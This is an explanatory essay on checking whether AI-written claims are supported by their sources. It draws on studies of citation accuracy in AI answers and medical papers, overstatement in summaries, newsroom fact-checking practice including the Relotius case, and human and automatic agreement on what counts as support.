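| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.3 | 31.8 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

The two small models at the bottom of the table often failed to attach a usable quotation, but Claude Opus 5 almost never did. It made 658 claims and attached word-for-word quotations to 645 of them. The quotations fully supported 244 of those claims, partly supported 399 and didn't support two. For the claims with quotations, the strict rate is therefore 37.8% and the lenient rate is 99.7%. The strict rate in the table is slightly lower, at 37.1%, because it is calculated over all 658 claims.

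The judge also had to say how each claim fell short. Zhang and colleagues distinguish four kinds of shortfall. One is the unsupported addition, and the other three are kinds of overstatement:

- Strength inflation makes advice or a finding firmer, for example by turning "may consider" into "should".
- Scope inflation extends a statement to more people, such as from patients with diabetes to all patients.
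- A causal upgrade turns an association into a cause.

Of Claude Opus 5's 401 shortfalls, 347 were additions, 40 were strength inflation, nine were scope inflation and five were causal upgrades. One addition was in advice to a pregnant patient to take 81 mg of aspirin a day, starting at 12 weeks, to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation gave the dose and the purpose but not the starting time.

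The judge's instructions may have increased the share of additions. The judge could call a claim an overstatement only if the quotation itself made the point in question, so it would probably have classed the near-collapse at Elm Street as an addition. However, when a claim had both faults, the judge had to record the overstatement.

### Badly chosen quotes or invented facts?

Claude Opus 5's strict rate was 37.1%, with 244 of its 658 claims fully supported. Another 345 were partially supported and had an unsupported addition. To test whether Claude had invented these additions, the researchers had DeepSeek V4 Flash search the guideline sections that Claude had read for passages that supported each whole claim. It found them for 316 of the 345, which brings the total to 560 supported claims, or 85.1%.

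For most of the additions, the model had evidence in front of it but didn't quote it. Claude Opus 5 chose quotations that left out evidence for part of what it had written, and quoting too little wasn't the main problem. It quoted about 286 characters per claim (the total length of the quotations divided by the number of claims), compared with 261 for GPT-5.4, which had twice the strict rate.

Of the remaining 98 claims, 13 had no usable quotation, two had a quotation that didn't support them at all, and 54 were overstatements, for which the researchers didn't run the search. The other 29, or 4.4% of all the claims, had an addition that the search couldn't find in the sections. Some of these additions may be inventions, and others may be correct facts from the model's training or come from passages that the search missed. On these figures, overstatement was more common than invention in Claude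 Opus 5's claims.

The 85.1% figure is less certain than the 37.1% figure. A program confirmed that the recovered passages were in the guidelines, but DeepSeek V4 Flash was the only judge of whether they supported the claims. Finding these passages also doesn't show that the model that generated the claims used them, since it may have already known the facts.

Both percentages are legitimate, but they measure support from different sources. The quotation alone fully supports 37.1% of the claims, while everything the model read supports at least 85.1%. A developer worried about false medical advice will care more about the second figure. But a nurse who sees only the quotation can't use it to confirm the 12 weeks, even if the guideline gives that time elsewhere.

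Claim length explains part of the gap between models. More than half of Claude Opus 5's quoted claims had at least 35 words, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's, and a longer claim contains more for a quotation to support. But GPT-5.4 also did better with short claims, fully supporting 81.0% of those under 25 words, compared with 59.3% for Claude Opus 5. If Claude Opus 5 had written GPT-5.4's mix of lengths but kept its own rate at each length, its strict rate would have risen only from about 38% to 45%.

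The instructions mattered more, because requesting a "short" quotation discourages a model from quoting everything a dense sentence needs. When the researchers asked instead for a passage supporting "every point" of the claim, the share of claims with full support rose to 54.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 88.2% for GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 5's original figure was also the lowest of three runs, and the two repeats gave 43.4% and 43.2%. With GPT-5-mini and Grok 4.3 as judges, its strict rate for quoted claims was 38.9% and 29.6%, respectively.

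A single sentence from a source often isn't enough evidence for a claim. Wang and colleagues give an example of a correct answer about a family relationship of a man called Alberic III. The cited sentence names him, but the relationship comes from the sentences after it. They also divided long documents into numbered pieces and varied the length of each piece from one sentence to 32. When they compared citations with similar total amounts of text, citation scores usually peaked with pieces of four or eight sentences.

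That result may overstate the benefit of longer pieces. Half of the score depends on the share of cited pieces that are relevant, and a long piece counts as relevant if any part of it is. The other half measures whether all the cited text together supports the statement. On that measure, the shortest pieces available did best in seven of the 16 combinations of model and amount of text. Longer quotations therefore don't solve the problem by themselves, and they give the reader more to search through.

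### Summaries that go further than the study

Additions were the main fault in the clinical answers, but summaries of research have a particular problem with overstatement. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 AI-written summaries with the abstracts or articles they were based on. They looked for three changes that make a conclusion broader:

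- A finding about particular people becomes a generic statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- The past tense becomes the present, so that what happened in one sample seems to hold generally.
- A description becomes a recommendation.

One abstract concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide was better than a placebo at improving blood sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 left out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in these patients. An editor can delete words that were added, but a broader conclusion often comes from leaving words out, so a checker that examines the remaining words one by one may find nothing wrong.

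A summary can make several of these changes at once. In one abstract, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of diabetes in women who had had it during pregnancy. In ChatGPT-4o's summary, every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". Peters and Chin-Yee list this as a change of tense, but it also turns an association into a causal claim.

Most models did worse when asked for accuracy. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had one of the three broad kinds of conclusion. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries had one.

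| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have backfired, just as telling people not to think of an elephant makes them think of one, but they didn't test this.

The researchers compared AI-written summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The human summaries did better, since the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the AI-written ones. Experts writing for other experts set a high standard, and university press officers might have done worse than they did.

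The study's latest tests took place in March 2025, so its rates are a poor guide to current systems. Its measure is also stricter than many readers would be. "Bariatric surgery is associated with" a lower risk of cancer counts as broader than "was associated with", although many careful writers use the present tense for a published result. The researchers measured departures from the source, as a test of support should, and didn't ask whether other evidence justified the broader conclusions.

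*Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests that language models may use too many generic statements because they overestimate how credible such statements are. *RIGOURATE* (2026) found that the more a scientific claim overstated its evidence, the more it used words such as "will", "guaranteed", "fully" and "exactly", while "show" and "demonstrate" became slightly less common. A program that looked only for claims to have demonstrated something would therefore miss much of the exaggeration.

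The source itself may overstate a result. *SciZoom* (2026) counted words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" in the abstracts of machine-learning papers, and found them 22.8% less common since language models came into use. The decline is consistent with researchers using AI to write their abstracts, but doesn't prove it. If an abstract omits a "may" that is in the paper, a summary can copy the abstract exactly and still overstate the result. A checker that compares the summary only with the abstract will find full support. It has to compare the summary with the full paper to find the missing word.

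## What do newsroom fact-checkers require?

A groundedness checker takes the Elm Street passage as given and checks which claims it supports. At a magazine with a fact-checking department, the passage would be a draft, and a fact-checker would have to confirm it before publication. They would look for the inspectors' report on the cracked piers and the council's records of the 11 weeks, and they would phone the spokesman about the June date. Much of this work is still comparing one text with another, but fact-checkers also ask questions that can't be answered by comparing texts.

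### Checking a proof

*How fact-checking and reporting mix* (Williams, 2020) presents a discussion among four current and former checkers at *The New Yorker*. One of them, Alexandra Schwartz, describes underlining every fact in a proof, down to the spelling of names. The checker crosses out each item after verifying it. In the Elm Street passage, a checker would underline the street name, the day, the numbers, the cracks and the spokesman's statement.

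The writer hands over the material behind the article, including documents and contact details for sources, named or not. Jonathan Blitzer, another former checker, recalls being surprised by how writers had assembled scenes they hadn't witnessed. An account of a drug chase in Mexico might combine a detail from a YouTube clip, part of an interview with an official and a photograph of the street. The checker has to match each detail to the record it came from, much as a program matches sub-claims to passages.

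In *The New Yorker’s chief fact-checker on how to get things right* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2017), Peter Canby, then the magazine's head of checking, explains that checkers began receiving writers' notes, tapes and transcripts after a Supreme Court case about disputed quotations in an article by Janet Malcolm. The checkers also try to speak to everyone an article mentions, including people it doesn't quote. For a 17,000-word article about an Iraqi SWAT team, two checkers phoned 42 people, some of whom were in combat and asked them to call back later. Checkers tell people the substance of their quotations but don't read out the exact words, because people who hear them tend to want to rewrite them.

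*Word by Word, Line by Line* (Rolzhausen, 2023) describes similar work at *The Atlantic*, where checkers verify broad generalisations as well as details and quotes. A very short article takes a few hours to check, and a legally difficult one can take months.

The German news magazine *Der Spiegel* relies more on documents and specialists. Columbia Journalism Review's *Inside the World’s Largest Fact Checking Operation* (2010) puts the magazine's checking and research department at about 80 full-time jobs. The checkers specialise by subject, and the medical checker is a former doctor. Science checkers read the original papers as well as the newspaper reports about them, so they could notice when a report has left out a qualifier such as "may". According to Digiday, a 2008 University of Hamburg paper counted 1,153 corrections by the department in a single issue.

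### Was the source in a position to know?

A recording of the spokesman would fully support the sentence "A council spokesman claimed that the last repairs would be finished by June", and a groundedness checker could stop there. A reporter also has to ask how the spokesman knew. His date is more reliable if he had seen the contractor's schedule than if he was repeating what a colleague had told him, although his words are the same in both cases.

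Reuters' *Standards & Values* tells journalists to weigh an unnamed source's track record, position and motive. Reuters publishes news from a single anonymous source only in exceptional cases. The source must be trusted and have direct knowledge of the situation, and the story needs special authorisation.

The news agency AP requires its reports to attribute any disputable fact that its own journalists did not witness, gather or confirm. Reuters explains that attribution lets readers judge how reliable the material is. It regards named sources as responsible for what they say but accepts that it remains liable for accuracy, and it takes sole responsibility for information from unnamed sources. A newsroom can therefore only partly do the "buck-passing" that philosophers of testimony describe.

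Reuters also forbids its journalists to write "sources" when they have only one. An AI answer that begins "Reports say" and links to a single page breaks this rule, even if the page contains everything that follows. A groundedness checker could catch this by counting the links. It could also look on the page for an explanation of how the source knew. But it can't tell from the page whether that explanation is true, so newsrooms that ask how a source knew are asking for more than support.

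### True words and false impressions

Fergus McIntosh, *The New Yorker*'s top checker under Canby in 2020, told the panel that a sentence can correctly identify something that happened and still not convey a fact if its presentation gives readers the wrong idea. Reuters warns against calling a modest rise in a share price a "surge" or a relatively small number of immigrants a "flood". By the same standard, a writer shouldn't say that cracks "riddled" the Elm Street bridge when inspectors found them in two of its six piers.

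Quotations can mislead too. Reuters lets its journalists delete a redundant word or clause if the sense stays the same, and expects the quotations they choose to represent what the speaker is saying. It also warns that if a French politician gives an interview to an American newspaper, translating the printed quotes back into French will almost certainly produce different words from the original. Reuters prefers reported speech in such cases, and an AI system that reads foreign coverage would be wise to do the same.

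Canby's checkers also examine arguments, and they raise serious gaps with the editors even if every sentence is correct. Jiayang Fan, who also moved from checking to writing, advises reporters to imagine how a hostile reader would attack the story, and Reuters tells its journalists to try to disprove a story as well as prove it. An automatic checker that searches only for a passage that supports the claim does not try to disprove it.

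Only the person who has a thought or feeling can witness it, and McIntosh advises particular care with statements about people's thoughts. When Fan wrote that a sense of malaise had come over her during an interview, the checker asked whether she had documentation for it.

### The Relotius case

In December 2018, *Der Spiegel* disclosed that one of its reporters, Claas Relotius, had been inventing material for years. He had written or contributed to about 60 articles for the magazine and its website and won about 40 prizes. Staff rechecked all the articles and found that almost all were inaccurate or wholly false. Fehrle, a member of the three-person commission that investigated the case, describes it in *The Relotius Scandal*.

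In Der Spiegel's *Der Fall Relotius* (2019), the commission describes how Relotius handled the magazine's fact-checkers. He pointed out minor problems to them and told them not to bother with other details, saying he had got those from the local police. When something was impossible to verify or contradicted other evidence, he often said that he had seen it himself or had read the files on site.

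Juan Moreno, a freelance reporter, exposed Relotius. The two were writing an article about the US-Mexico border, and Relotius's part described a militia member called Chris Jaeger. Moreno found a *New York Times* story in which the same man was called Chris Maloof. He warned the checker responsible, who replied that his job was only to verify the text in the normal way and that otherwise he had to believe the author.

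Moreno then travelled to the US to find the people in the story. Maloof told him on video that he didn't know Relotius, and showed the backs of his hands, which lacked the tattoos described in the article. Relotius responded with an altered email that seemed to prove he had interviewed another member of the militia. Ullrich Fichtner, who was about to become one of the magazine's chief editors, thought the email strong enough to cast doubt on the videos. To show how easy such evidence was to fake, Moreno had a friend send the magazine an absurd message vouching for Relotius, from an address almost identical to one that appeared in Relotius's defence. Editors discovered the alteration only after opening Relotius's work email account.

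A checker comparing the article with the altered email would have found support for the interview. But documents can still be useful for checking. Moreno's first clues came from published articles, and the commission lists the checking department's failure to spot errors among the causes of the scandal. The documents in Relotius's favour came from Relotius himself, while those against him came from other people.

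AI research agents raise a similar problem when they keep notes on the pages they read. A checker that compares the final report only with those notes depends on the agent for its evidence. The checker should retrieve the pages itself, as the program in the study of clinical answers did when it searched the guidelines for each quotation.

People can also rely too much on an earlier check. In 2017, journalists at *Der Spiegel*'s television arm filmed a boy in Iraq whom Relotius had written about, and found that several details didn't match the article. They didn't investigate further, partly because they assumed the checkers had verified the article. The label "supported" could also discourage readers from investigating a claim if they don't know what the checker compared.

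Lucas Graves of Oxford's Reuters Institute said in a story carried by the Bangor Daily News (2018) that magazine fact-checking isn't designed to catch deliberate fabrication. *Der Spiegel*'s own account, quoted on the blog ayjay, also describes on-the-ground reporting as dependent on trust in the journalist. The magazine has since tightened its rules. According to Fehrle, reporters must now document their research more fully and in a form others can verify, and an ombudsman's office follows up readers' doubts. She thinks another such fabrication is hardly possible if staff follow the rules, though a pessimist might say they only make fabrication harder.

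The Online News Association's *Case Study* describes an experimental AI tool that the Spiegel Group built for routine checks. Such a tool may give checkers more time for claims that depend on a reporter's word.

### When several reports are one source

In 2015, Relotius wrote about Kathryn Rawlins, an Englishwoman who had used a First World War shell as a vase. The shell existed, and he had exchanged emails with her and spoken to her briefly by phone. But he apparently copied many details from British newspapers, including the false claim that the shell was still live when she called the police. Rawlins later confirmed that his article had the same errors as theirs. A checker who compared it with those newspapers could therefore have found several reports that supported its false claims.

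Schwartz notes that something "being reported everywhere" may still be wrong. Suppose each of three reporters has a 10% chance of getting the reason for the Elm Street closure wrong. If they work independently, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, but if two copy the third, it is still 10%.

Copying is common in the news. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales looked for near-duplicates among 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019. Their program linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy from another outlet, and the true share is probably higher because their sample contained only some of each story's copies. They classified 150 linked pairs, with an AI assistant drafting the labels. Of these, 52 were news-agency stories, 40 were from outlets with the same owner, 22 were syndicated material, eight were press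 releases, and one was a republished article. The other 27 were false matches, such as two pages with the same login text.

To test whether AI judges treat copies as confirmation, Metales and colleagues wrote false claims about invented people, so the judges couldn't know the answer from training. They showed each judge a claim alone or with reports from invented news outlets, and asked whether the claim was true. The table gives the percentage of 80 false claims that each judge accepted.

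| Judge | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies, with a note that they are one source | Three different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 74 | 34 |
| phi4 14B | 21 | 90 | 82 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 79 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 0 | 100 |

Without a report, no judge accepted more than 1% of the claims. Adding two more copies of a report greatly increased acceptance by Llama and phi4, but the increases for the two Gemini models were not statistically significant. Flash already accepted almost every claim that appeared in a single report. When phi4 could also answer "unsure", it did so for 68% of the claims with one report, but with three copies it called 96% of them true.

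With ten copies, Llama accepted 44% of the claims and phi4 accepted 50%, both well below their figures for three. The number of outlets also mattered. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%.

According to the note given to the judges, all the reports were reprints of one wire story. The note had little effect on Llama and phi4. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim, although it had accepted 64% based on one report. If it had counted the copies as one source, its acceptance rate should have returned to about 64%. It also rejected true claims about invented people when they came with the note, so a mistaken note could make such a judge reject accurate news.

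None of these four models is among the best available now, and a one-sentence claim about a person who doesn't exist gives a judge little else to consider. Every report stated the claim, so the experiment is about truth rather than support. The models mistakenly treated more copies of the claim as more evidence that it was true.

Metales and colleagues also tried removing copies before the judge saw them. In a simulation, a simple counting rule that accepted any claim once it had three reports accepted every copied lie but only a quarter of the true stories, because many true stories had only one or two reports.

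Grouping the copies worked better, but a language model can reword an article so thoroughly that text matching finds no link. Metales and colleagues therefore measured how many of the names, dates, numbers and quotations in a later report were new. An independent reporter usually adds some, for example by finding another witness, while a rewrite adds few. They inserted claims into real articles and showed phi4 only one report from each group of suspected copies. The share of reworded lies it accepted fell from 67% to 14%, and the share of truths it accepted fell by 2.4 percentage points.

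The method is much weaker on human rewriting. It flagged only 17% of 63 real pairs in which two journalists had drawn on the same source, because journalists who rewrite a press release often add details of their own. It also can't detect when two outlets agree on a lie without copying each other. Metales and colleagues suggest looking at agency credits, ownership, publication times and shared errors, all of which journalists already use. The live shell in Relotius's article is an example of a shared error.

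If an AI answer links to three pages that carry the same wire story, it has only one source. A groundedness checker should still accept each link, because each page supports the claim. But if the answer adds that "several outlets confirmed" the story, the checker should test that as a separate claim.

### How AI assistants handle the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC applied journalists' standards to AI assistants in 2025. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news. Professional journalists assessed the answers, which were in 14 languages.

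In the EBU (2025) study, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing was the most common cause, with serious problems in 31% of answers, while 20% had major problems with accuracy. The EBU counts missing, misleading and incorrect attributions as sourcing problems. The 31% can therefore include accurate answers with no attribution, so it is not a rate of unsupported claims. If all the answers with serious sourcing problems or major accuracy problems were among the 45%, at least 6% of all answers had both.

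The EBU and BBC found significant sourcing problems in 72% of Gemini's answers but in fewer than 25% of those from each of the other assistants. They were particularly concerned about answers that wrongly attributed a false claim to a news organisation, since readers may blame the organisation.

ASIS International reports that 81% of the answers had at least one problem, counting minor ones. It also compares the results with a BBC study from February 2025, in which 51% of answers to questions about BBC news had significant problems. The comparable figure in the later study was 37%. All four assistants now run on newer models, so these percentages apply to the 2025 products. According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

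### Citations in medical papers

People also cite sources that don't support what they write, and medical researchers have been measuring since the 1980s how often this happens. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 citations. It estimates that 16.9% of the citations were wrong in some way (95% interval, 14.1% to 20.0%). In 8.0% of the citations, the error was major, which usually means the source did not support the claim at all.

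One paper claimed that people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, have an intact immediate memory span, but the sources it cited didn't mention the syndrome. An example of a minor error is citing a study as having "42 patients" when it described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

Many of the studies also count it as an error to cite a review for a finding that the review took from somewhere else. Such secondary citations made up about 5.3% of the total in the 18 studies that reported them. A review can support the claim, so a groundedness checker would accept some of these citations. The objection is that readers don't find the claim in its original form, and that secondary citations often contain errors themselves. *Der Spiegel*'s science checkers avoid the problem by going to the original paper.

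The error rate has not improved over time. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) estimated it at 25.4%, but much of the difference from the new review's estimate comes from a change in method. Some studies reported only the number of references. Because papers often cite the same reference more than once, this made the share of errors look too high. For the new review, Baethge and Jergas estimated the missing citation counts, and the recalculated rate for the older studies was 17.0%.

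That correction may go too far. The 24 studies that needed no such estimate had an average error rate of 21.5%, compared with 12.7% for the 22 that needed one. Error rates also vary widely between studies, and Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new study could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%.

The AI figures look worse than those for medical papers, but the two aren't directly comparable. In *Cited but Not Verified*, between 23% and 61% of frontier models' citations didn't support the claim. An automatic judge assessed those citations, while people assessed the medical papers and could excuse a loose paraphrase that a strict judge would reject. The AI reports also covered other subjects and cited web pages rather than journal articles. A fair comparison would give the same raters a mix of human and AI claims on one subject, without telling them who wrote which.

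## Do people and automatic checkers agree on what is supported?

To compare human and AI citations fairly, researchers need raters who agree on what counts as support. Developers also need such raters to test a groundedness checker, because they score it against human labels. If two careful people agree on only 80 of 100 claims, a checker that agrees with one of them on 80 may be as good as the other person.

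### A hundred votes on one pair

Researchers who built NLI datasets usually collected a few labels for each pair of texts and kept the majority label, which treats disagreement as error. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) tested that assumption and found that disagreements very often persisted when more ratings were collected or raters saw a different amount of context.

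Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took 100 pairs from each of five datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI, and showed each pair to 50 online workers. The workers moved a slider to show how likely the claim was, from definitely false to definitely true. In the example in the instructions, a woman is on a beach with her feet in the water. The slider belongs far to the right for "The woman is outside", far to the left for "The woman is in her living room", and in the middle for "The woman has brown hair". Removing unreliable workers and pairs with too few ratings left 496 pairs, with an average of 39 ratings each.

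If disagreement were only noise, the ratings for a pair should cluster around a single value. For each pair, the researchers set aside ten ratings and fitted two statistical models to the rest, one with a single cluster and one that could have several. They then tested which model better predicted the ten ratings. For most pairs, neither model did better. When one did, it was usually the model with several clusters, which suggests that the clusters were real groups of opinion.

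Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 labels for each of 3,113 pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI. They chose pairs for which only three of the five original labels agreed. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, also includes items from another task and contains 464,500 labels in total. Workers had to pass an entry test, and the researchers kept testing them with easy items.

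The new majority label differed from the old one for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs. In one SNLI pair, the caption describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the claim is "A woman is listening to music". Three of the original five workers had chosen entailment, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose neutral. Other pairs remained divided. One caption describes a person "gliding with a huge parachute", and the claim says the person is "falling to safety with the parachute". Fifty workers chose entailment and 50 chose neutral.

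Nie and colleagues then had a separate group of workers label each pair in a sample another 100 times. The two groups had the same majority label on 94% of the SNLI pairs and 86% of the MultiNLI pairs, but the new group's majority matched the original five-vote labels on only 77.5% and 66%. RoBERTa-large, one of the best NLI models of the time, scored 74.9% and 67.4% against those original labels, so it seemed about as good as people. Against the 100-vote labels it scored only 78.7% and 63.5%, well below the second group of workers, which shows that the unreliable original labels had obscured most of the gap between the model and people.

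### Two readings of a split vote

Suppose that 100 people judge *Four piers had no cracks* and 60 of them call it supported. One explanation is that everyone reads the Elm Street passage the same way and thinks the claim is likely but not certain. Their votes differ only because some people demand more certainty than others. The other explanation is that the passage has two readings and people are confident in whichever one they adopt. The 60 who call the claim supported take "two of its six piers" as the result of inspecting all six, and the other 40 take it as what the inspectors had found so far.

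A slider can help distinguish these explanations, because shared uncertainty should produce one cluster of moderate ratings, while two confident readings should produce two clusters further apart. ChaosNLI's votes can't distinguish them because each worker chose a single label. In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) instead looked for causes of disagreement in the texts of 510 MultiNLI pairs, most of them from ChaosNLI. They found ten, some in the meaning of the sentences, some in gaps in the instructions and some in the raters' habits.

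- Shared uncertainty probably explains the votes on a pair in which someone says "It's absurd but I can't help it" and Sir James nods. The claim is that Sir James thinks it's absurd. Sixty-three workers chose entailment, 35 neutral and two contradiction. A nod often means agreement, but not always.
- Different readings explain a pair about what seems to be a stadium. The speaker complains that it isn't large enough and that about 40,000 people had to squeeze in. The claim is "It doesn't hold many people". Three of the original five workers chose entailment, two chose contradiction and nobody chose neutral. They apparently disagreed about whether 40,000 is many.
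- Clearer instructions could settle a pair about Nur Jahan, whose father served as Mughal Prime Minister. The claim is that her husband, Jahangir, served as Mughal Prime Minister. Entailment got 24 votes, neutral 45 and contradiction 31. The texts contradict each other only if they refer to the same term of office.

People can also agree on a label that a strict definition would reject. One text states that 58 percent of a hospital company's beds lie empty, and the claim adds "said the report", although the text mentions no report. Ninety-seven of 100 workers still chose entailment. Jiang and de Marneffe suggest that people tend to overlook small additions that aren't the main point of a sentence. The traffic figure in the sentence about the bridge's closure is also outside the main point, although it adds much more information.

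Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, argue that researchers should treat ambiguous text separately, because better instructions won't remove the ambiguity. They propose that a system first detect an ambiguous text, then write out each reading and judge the claim against each one. But they concede that no established method exists for separating disagreements over ambiguous text from those due to vague instructions or raters' habits. They also note that raters can choose the same label while understanding the text differently, so even a unanimous vote can hide an ambiguity.

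If readers split because they share the same moderate confidence, an AI system writing about the piers can say that four piers "probably" had no cracks. If they split because the passage has two readings, it is more informative to say that the inspectors found cracks in two piers and that the passage doesn't mention the condition of the other four.

### How well people agree on AI-written claims

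The annotators who applied the "according to" test to AI output had alphas between .69 and .79. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) reports a lower alpha for a harder task. The researchers used an AI system to answer 20 questions from a collection of 1,479 news articles and extracted 560 claims from its answers. Four hired annotators and one of the researchers compared each claim with nine or ten articles. Their instructions suggested asking whether they would be comfortable saying "According to the news articles" followed by the claim.

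Agreement between annotators, measured by alpha, was .49 overall. Annotators could mark a label as uncertain. Alpha was .68 for the 56% of claims that nobody marked and .38 for the rest. Annotators therefore had some idea of which claims were difficult, and a developer can collect this information by adding one column to a spreadsheet.

Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed the disagreements and found some mistakes and some reasonable differences in interpretation. They used the majority label for 81% of the claims and one researcher's label for the other 19%, where the claim needed evidence from other articles, no label had a majority, or the other annotators had made a mistake. For that 19%, a checker's score measures its agreement with one person.

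People agree much more closely on some other tasks. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026), two annotators saw only the passages that an AI system had cited. They agreed on whether the passages supported the claim in 94 of 100 cases, with a kappa of .81. In *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026), two annotators trained in computer science used detailed guidelines to label 300 claims from peer reviews, and reached a kappa of about .96. Short sources, precise instructions and training all probably help. But close agreement doesn't show that the definition is good, because two annotators can apply a bad definition consistently.

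### How checkers reach a verdict

An NLI model takes a source and a claim and returns probabilities for entailment, neutral and contradiction. Many of these models can process only a short text at a time, so a program has to split a long source into chunks. AlignScore uses chunks of about 350 tokens (words or parts of words) and scores each one against the claim. A developer can then keep the highest score or average the highest few. INFUSE ranks single sentences and adds them to a set of evidence until the probability of neutral starts to rise.

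Scoring chunks separately is a poor way to check a claim that combines evidence. The claim *For 11 weeks, lorries could not use any bridge in town* needs support from both the Elm Street passage and the council's road guide, and neither would get a high score alone.

Some developers train small models specifically to check claims. One version of MiniCheck, from Bespoke Labs, has seven billion parameters and reads about 32,000 tokens at once. Bespoke Labs reported that MiniCheck outperformed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and AlignScore's developers reported that their model outperformed GPT-4 on standard benchmarks.

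A prompted judge is a general language model that receives the claim, the source and written instructions, and returns a label, often with a reason. A developer can change its definition of support by rewriting a sentence in the prompt. But the judge may rely on what it learned in training instead of the source.

VeriTrail uses a prompted model to check claims in text that an AI system produced in several steps, such as a summary of summaries. Starting with the texts that the system used in the last step, the model selects sentences relevant to the claim and gives a verdict. VeriTrail then repeats this for each earlier step until it reaches the original source. If a summary supports a claim but the text it summarizes does not, the error probably arose when the system wrote the summary. The same procedure could show at which step the spokesman disappeared from the texts about the June date.

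### What a threshold does

AlignScore, INFUSE and MiniCheck return scores, so a developer has to choose the threshold at which a claim counts as "supported". These invented scores show how that choice affects the verdicts on six claims about the bridge.

| Claim | Score | Threshold of .5 | Threshold of .9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge was closed for 11 weeks. | .99 | Supported | Supported |
| Inspectors found cracks in a third of the piers. | .86 | Supported | Not supported |
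| Four piers had no cracks. | .63 | Supported | Not supported |
| The last repairs will be finished by June. | .57 | Supported | Not supported |
| Lorries were sent another way during the closure. | .41 | Not supported | Not supported |
| The bridge was close to collapse when it was shut. | .12 | Not supported | Not supported |

The lower threshold accepts the claim that gives the June date without attributing it to the spokesman, and the higher one rejects the claim that requires only simple arithmetic. A threshold of .6 would avoid both errors here, but no threshold can separate the claims correctly when an unsupported one scores higher than a supported one. If the June claim had scored .90, every threshold low enough to accept the arithmetic claim would also accept the June claim.

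Nie and colleagues compared the probabilities from nine NLI models with the 100 votes on each pair. On the MultiNLI pairs, none of the models came closer to the workers' votes, by the main measure, than giving each label a probability of one third. A score of .6 from one of these models is therefore not a reliable prediction that 60% of people would accept the claim. The models date from 2020 or earlier, but developers of newer scorers still have to test whether their scores reflect human opinion.

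The best threshold also depends on the text. When Metropolitansky and Larson tried thresholds from .5 to .9, AlignScore did best at .6 on book summaries and at .9 on answers about the news. They identified these thresholds using human labels, which a developer checking new material may not have.

VeriTrail has a different control, the number of consecutive rejections after which it stops looking for support. The table shows its results, as percentages, for two settings on the book summaries, along with those of other checkers.

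| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, stopping after one rejection | 82.8 | 86.5 |
| VeriTrail, stopping after three | 96.4 | 70.8 |
| GPT-4o with retrieved passages | 83.3 | 69.8 |
| MiniCheck | 77.7 | 60.4 |
| AlignScore | 73.6 | 61.5 |
| INFUSE | 36.8 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with the whole book | 90.3 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini with the whole book | 98.7 | 17.7 |

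VeriTrail's two settings have similar averages, 84.6% and 83.6%, but the stricter one rejects more supported claims and the looser one accepts more unsupported ones. GPT-4.1 Mini accepted nearly every claim. VeriTrail's own developers ran this comparison, and the general models in it are now old. Still, it suggests that a checker that does well on standard benchmarks may not do well on books, which averaged 118,000 tokens in this study.

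About 86% of the claims in the book summaries were supported, so even a moderate rate of wrong rejections produced many false alarms. Only 29.9% of the claims that MiniCheck rejected were unsupported, so an editor who checked every rejection would have spent most of the time on supported claims.

### Eight judges and 624 citations

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) at the consultancy PwC tested newer judges. None of the judges is PwC's own, but the benchmark uses the method that a PwC team developed for *Cited but Not Verified*.

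The benchmark consists of one long report on 25 topics, ranging from black holes to sourdough baking. The researchers deliberately introduced errors into about 60% of its cited claims, for example by changing dates, swapping cause and effect or overgeneralizing. One altered claim describes a Taylor series, a tool from calculus, as a *finite* sum of terms. The cited textbook is relevant but contradicts the claim, because it defines the series as an infinite sum.

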